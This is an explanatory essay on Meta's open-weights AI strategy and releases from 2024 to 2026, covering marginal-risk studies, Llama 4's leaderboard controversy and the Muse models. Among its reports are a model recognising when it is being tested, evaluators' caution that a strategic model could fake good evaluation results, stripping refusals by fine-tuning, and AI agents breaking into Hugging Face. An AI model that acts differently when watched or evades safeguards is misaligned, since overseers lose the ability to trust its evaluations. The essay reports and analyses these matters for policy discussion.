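A week after Zuckerberg's essay, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had ordered. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and be ready to act. Meta had lobbied for that outcome, but the NTIA did not accept Zuckerberg's claim that open models would be safer.

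*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) offered some evidence from Meta's own testing. It reports a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems. They did one hacking exercise with only the internet to help them, then a similar one with the largest Llama 3.1 model as well. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Comparing results with and without the model is the right way to assess marginal risk, but 62 people are too few to reveal a modest effect, and employees using the model as Meta supplied it are a poor stand-in for criminals who have altered it.

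OpenAI addressed that last weakness in August 2025, before it released the open-weights model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the best open models from other companies. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields, and o3 fell below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. In biology, the altered gpt-oss may have been slightly ahead of the other open models. OpenAI was testing its own model and wanted to release it, but the test was much more demanding than checking whether the finished product refuses bad requests.

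Its conclusion covered only the models of one summer. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a developer releasing weights for a model as capable as those agents could not rely on a comparison with o3. Judging releases by marginal risk has another problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise some danger by 3 per cent, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the danger ends up about 34 per cent greater.

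O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models safer to release with open weights. For *Deep Ignorance*, they filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, so that the models would lack dangerous knowledge rather than refuse to share it. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this training more than ten times better than models protected by the usual methods applied after pretraining, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer.

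This is the most promising result for anyone who wants open weights while limiting the risk of weapons, although the models were about one-sixtieth the size of the largest Llama 3.1. They could also still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering works better for facts than for skills. A developer can leave out papers on a particular virus, but any good programmer knows much of what a hacker knows. The method also makes the undisclosed training data relevant to safety, since outsiders cannot check the filtering if a developer will not describe its data.

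### Llama goes to war

Zuckerberg's argument about hostile states was tested within months, when Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the story, described a paper from that June by six researchers at three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science. They had adapted the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which they did not have to steal, into a chatbot called ChatBIT for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

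According to GZERO Media, Meta said that the researchers had broken its ban on military use and that it had taken action, but did not say what action. It also called a single outdated model "irrelevant" to the global competition over AI. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that such a ban is hard to enforce once a model is released, and an army laboratory in Beijing has little to fear from Meta's licence. Meta's second answer was better, because the model was more than a year old, the researchers had added only a small amount of military text, and China had capable models of its own. The marginal risk from ChatBIT was therefore probably small.

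Three days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to American agencies and contractors working on national security. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, presented this as a way to help the United States in the global race for AI leadership. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril. The Deccan Herald reported that the decision was an exception to the ban on military use. Meta must have planned it before the news from China, rather than in reply to it. On the day Meta opened Llama to these partners, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that its engineers had already built the model into a tool for working through large amounts of text on the company's own premises. Open weights suit this use because secret documents never have to leave the building.

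Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that the company was contravening its own policy and had created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. Meta was entitled to waive its own rule, which until then had restrained Lockheed Martin, a company that obeys contracts, but not the Chinese army's researchers. The waiver removed that disadvantage for the Americans but gave them no lead, since both sides could download the same model. Because an open release prevents a country from keeping a model from others, it can gain a lead only by putting the model to use faster.

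Clegg made a better argument in March 2024, when he warned the NTIA that if America restricted open models, foreign ones could become the global norm. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) quoted him as saying, "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others." Washington did not restrict open models, but foreign ones advanced anyway. By August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) was describing the recent progress of Chinese open-weights models as "stunning". In a new essay that month, Zuckerberg asked for the removal of hurdles that made it harder for American models to compete.

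## From Llama 4 to closed models and back, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, and within days people were arguing about whether the company had exaggerated how good the models were.

Meta released two models that day, Scout with 109 billion weights and Maverick with 400 billion. It also described a third, Behemoth, which had nearly 2 trillion and was still in training. All three use a design called mixture of experts. Some layers of such a model contain many parallel blocks of weights, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Scout and Maverick each use about 17 billion weights per token. Maverick therefore needs roughly a twenty-fourth as much arithmetic per token as the largest Llama 3.1, which used all 405 billion of its weights.

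This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need a different expert and the computer has to keep them all loaded. Even with its weights rounded to four bits, Scout takes up about 55 GB. Many of the hobbyists who had run the first Llama on a laptop could not run either of the new models.

### The model on the leaderboard

Meta advertised Maverick with its score on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess, where a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. Maverick scored 1,417, second only to a Google model. But the score belonged to what Meta called in its announcement an "experimental chat version", not to the version people could download.

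The experimental model wrote long, chummy answers full of emoji, and voters liked them. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. The downloadable Maverick ranked around 32nd when the site tested it.

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 that Meta had tested on LMArena before Llama 4's release. If 27 equally good models are each scored with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

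A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to the tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the Llama work, denied it and attributed users' uneven results to early problems at the companies hosting the models. A year later, *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentioned the allegation again. The leaderboard complaint is much better supported, since anyone could download Maverick and see that it behaved differently from the version on the leaderboard.

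### A new laboratory and a new caution

Zuckerberg responded by hiring new leaders from outside. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3bn for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which labels data for training models, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, to run what became Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July Murphy described the aim as a "start-up-like unit", free of Meta's bureaucracy but able to draw on its money.

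The Decoder reported that Behemoth was on hold because it failed to meet quality standards. It also cited a Financial Times report that Meta was letting its teams use other companies' models. BNP Paribas estimated the extra research spending on superintelligence at $1.5bn to $3.5bn a year.

On the day of Murphy's post, Zuckerberg published a letter on superintelligence, by which he meant AI more capable than people. He wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Fortune (2025) compared this with his essay of the year before, in which he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". TechCrunch covered the letter under the headline *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (2025). Meta said that its position had not changed and that it expected to train both open and closed models.

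Zuckerberg had always allowed for withholding a dangerous model, so the letter did not flatly contradict his earlier position. But it changed the emphasis at a time when Meta's best unreleased model was disappointing rather than dangerous.

### Murphy's report of 29 August 2025

A month later, Murphy, Criddle and Hammond (2025) described in *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* what they called the most dramatic reorganisation of senior leadership in Meta's 20-year history. They reported that Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta and even signed the employment paperwork. Shortly afterwards, according to four people familiar with the matter, Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist.

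Meta's spokesperson replied that Zhao had been the scientific lead from the outset, and that the company had waited for the team to be in place before formalising his title. This responds to the suggestion that the title was a reward for staying, but not to the claim that he nearly left, some details of which Wired had reported first.

Other recruits did leave, including Ethan Knight after a few weeks. Avi Verma, formerly of OpenAI, completed Meta's onboarding but never appeared for his first day. Rishabh Agarwal, who had started in April, wrote on X that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". More than half a dozen longer-serving employees also announced they were leaving, including Chaya Nayak after nine years and Loredana Crisan after ten. Meta called some attrition normal for an organisation of its size.

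The people who had been in charge of Llama lost authority. Al-Dahle had no team to lead. Chris Cox, the chief product officer and an old ally of Zuckerberg, no longer oversaw generative AI, because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. Meta said Cox "remains heavily involved" in AI more broadly. LeCun kept his post but now answered to Wang. Meta had just divided its AI staff into four teams, its fourth overhaul in six months, and Mimansa Jaiswal, a research scientist there, joked that "one more reorg and everything will be fixed."

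Wang ran the most secretive team, TBD, short for "to be determined". Some people told the reporters that his manner was grating and that he had never managed teams in a company of this kind. Others were pleased with the new leadership, especially Zhao, whom they thought decisive, and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, who was to build the models into Meta's apps.

The evidence behind these claims varies a good deal. The newspaper had seen the memo in which Meta froze hiring for all but critical roles on its AI teams. The claim that Zuckerberg was pressing Wang to reach superintelligence faster came from only one person, and Meta blamed it on "dramatic, navel-gazing busybodies". One former insider said new recruits were frustrated at having to compete for the computing power they had been promised. Meta replied that it believed TBD had more computing power per researcher than anyone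 in the industry, which could be true on average even if some researchers went short.

People familiar with the matter said Meta was no longer working on releasing Behemoth to the public because it had not performed as hoped, and that TBD was building newer models instead. At least in this case, the caution about safety in Zuckerberg's letter does not explain why Meta withheld a model.

### LeCun's departure

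In November the Financial Times reported in *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit* that LeCun also planned to leave. Melissa Heikkilä was the story's first-named author. LeCun had told associates he would leave within months, and he was in early talks to raise money for a company that would continue his work on world models. He declined to comment, but confirmed the news later that month.

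His laboratory had been shrinking. Joelle Pineau, the vice-president for AI research, had left in May, and in October Meta laid off about 600 people from its AI research unit. The newspaper linked the departure to Zuckerberg's decision to move away from long-term research and release products faster. In late October Meta's shares had fallen by 12.6 per cent, cutting its market value by almost $240bn, after Zuckerberg signalled that spending could pass $100bn in 2026.

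Heikkilä interviewed LeCun for the newspaper in January 2026. He told her that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. The combined scores therefore don't describe any single model, because the version tuned for conversation may be worse at mathematics than the version tested on it.

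LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI group. This fits what Murphy and her colleagues had written about Al-Dahle in August. LeCun called Wang inexperienced in research and the new recruits "completely LLM-pilled". He also complained that Meta's product teams had chosen safe, proven ideas over his laboratory's new ones.

He was well placed to know but hardly neutral, since he had just started a rival venture after Meta made him report to Wang. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have learned about the benchmarks from colleagues. His admission is credible mainly because LMArena had already established part of it.

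### Muse Spark, a closed model

Meta announced Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first product, on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark led on some tests of health knowledge and working with images but trailed in coding and long tasks.

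Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives a better idea of what opening such a model would involve. Before adding safeguards, Meta's testers could not rule out that Muse Spark would materially help someone use chemical or biological weapons, and rated it "high risk". Meta then trained it to refuse such requests, set up systems to catch people who kept trying, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. With these safeguards in place, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The deployed system refused 98 per cent of requests in one biological test, compared with 75.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

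Of those three safeguards, only the refusals would travel with a downloaded model, and people can train refusals away.

The same tests also provide some evidence that opening the weights might have added little danger. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the steps where someone trying to make a weapon is likely to get stuck. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on biological threats, compared with 56.3 for the best open model. It led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats, and they tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. In hacking, Muse Spark was well behind the best closed models. It solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in one set, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent.

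Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark remarked more often than any other model Apollo had seen that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real users. Meta investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested for dangerous abilities. It added that a sufficiently strategic model could in principle make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

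In June Murphy published *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, a feature on Wang's first year. According to its summary, Muse Spark had brought "momentum", but doubts remained about whether Wang could catch up with Meta's rivals.

### August 2026: a small open model and a long essay

On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. At four bits each, the weights take up about 15 GB, so a good laptop can run the model. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. The licence doesn't exclude the largest companies or list banned uses, so its terms are much more generous than those of any Llama licence.

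Meta also said it would release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, in the "coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Zuckerberg explained his reasoning in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of some 6,500 words that Jamie John reported on for the Financial Times. He argues that the main danger of superintelligence is that a few companies, governments or the AI itself might control it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, where he expects that universal access would help defenders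 repair every system.

The lawyer example works well because opposing lawyers' skills directly offset each other in court, but nothing offsets a pathogen in that way. Zuckerberg concedes that biological risk calls for "additional humility" because there is little history to go on, and he proposes controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of cures. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that with a model it runs itself, but with open weights it would be too late for every copy already downloaded.

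Much of the essay also argues for wide access to AI rather than for open weights. Zuckerberg's remedy for concentrated power is to give billions of people their own AI agent, free or cheap, and Meta can do this through its apps while keeping the weights and control of the agents. He offers a private mode in which even Meta could not read a user's information, but Meta could still change or withdraw the product. In September he told a podcast that laboratories which train more advanced models and don't release them are doing something "quite dangerous", as The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* reported. That criticism does not apply to a closed model that anyone can use.

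Zuckerberg promised that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This is better than leaving the decision to him alone, but he controls a majority of the votes that elect the board, so its directors can restrain him only as long as he allows it.

Fortune (2026) published a reply from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He said Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to bring about a pause. His disagreement with Zuckerberg is about something more basic than open weights, since Zuckerberg thinks many superintelligent systems would check one another and Aguirre doubts that people would control any of them.

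### Chinese rivals and the right to distil

On policy, Zuckerberg's main concern was that the best open models might not be American. Nolan named the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot as the competition. Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models, arguing that this would leave Americans with worse AI. Instead, he wanted Washington to relax the limits on training data and let American developers use distillation.

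Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark, which nobody objects to. A company that owns the stronger model, the "teacher", can use the probability *p* that the teacher gives to each possible next token. If the "student" gives that token probability *q*, the company can adjust the student to reduce the sum of −*p* log *q* over all the tokens. This teaches the student which wrong answers were nearly right. An outsider who pays to use a closed model usually gets only the finished text, and so needs a very large number of answers to train a student.

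Distillation by outsiders causes the dispute. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Zuckerberg answered with the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe".

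This argument has some merit, since every language model learns from text that other people wrote, and a ban that bound only American companies would help their competitors. But Meta had not always held the principle, as the Llama 2 licence forbade users to improve other models with its outputs. The principle also favours companies that are behind, which in August 2026 included Meta. It is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's support for export controls on chips. He praised the controls for slowing foreign laboratories, and unrestricted distillation would help those laboratories catch up.

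### The Muse Spark weights

Meta released the larger model on 15 October under the new name Muse Spark Open, about nine weeks after promising it. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the model Zuckerberg had promised. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token.

Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. That is plausible if each of its 816 billion weights takes one byte, for a total of 816 GB. Each token requires reading 42 GB of weights, which takes about 35 milliseconds on Apple's chip at 1.2 TB a second. If the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, faster than most people read. If the model used all its weights for every token,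 they would produce only one or two tokens a second.

Meta released its small model, Muse Glimmer, on standard open-source terms but kept some commercial control over the large one, much as it had with Llama. The large model has a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let "many developers" use it for free.

This was also not Meta's newest work. Three days earlier, Zuckerberg and Wang had discussed the launch of its Muse Wonder model on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In the episode, *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled preparing to commit $100bn or $200bn before he had seen the models, and asking, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?"

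Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and said the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. It published detailed results in a model card (a technical summary released with the weights) and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Such training helps against a casual user who asks for something dangerous, but it is harder to know how well it withstands a skilled person's attempts to remove it. Outsiders started downloading the model before Meta had published the full report.
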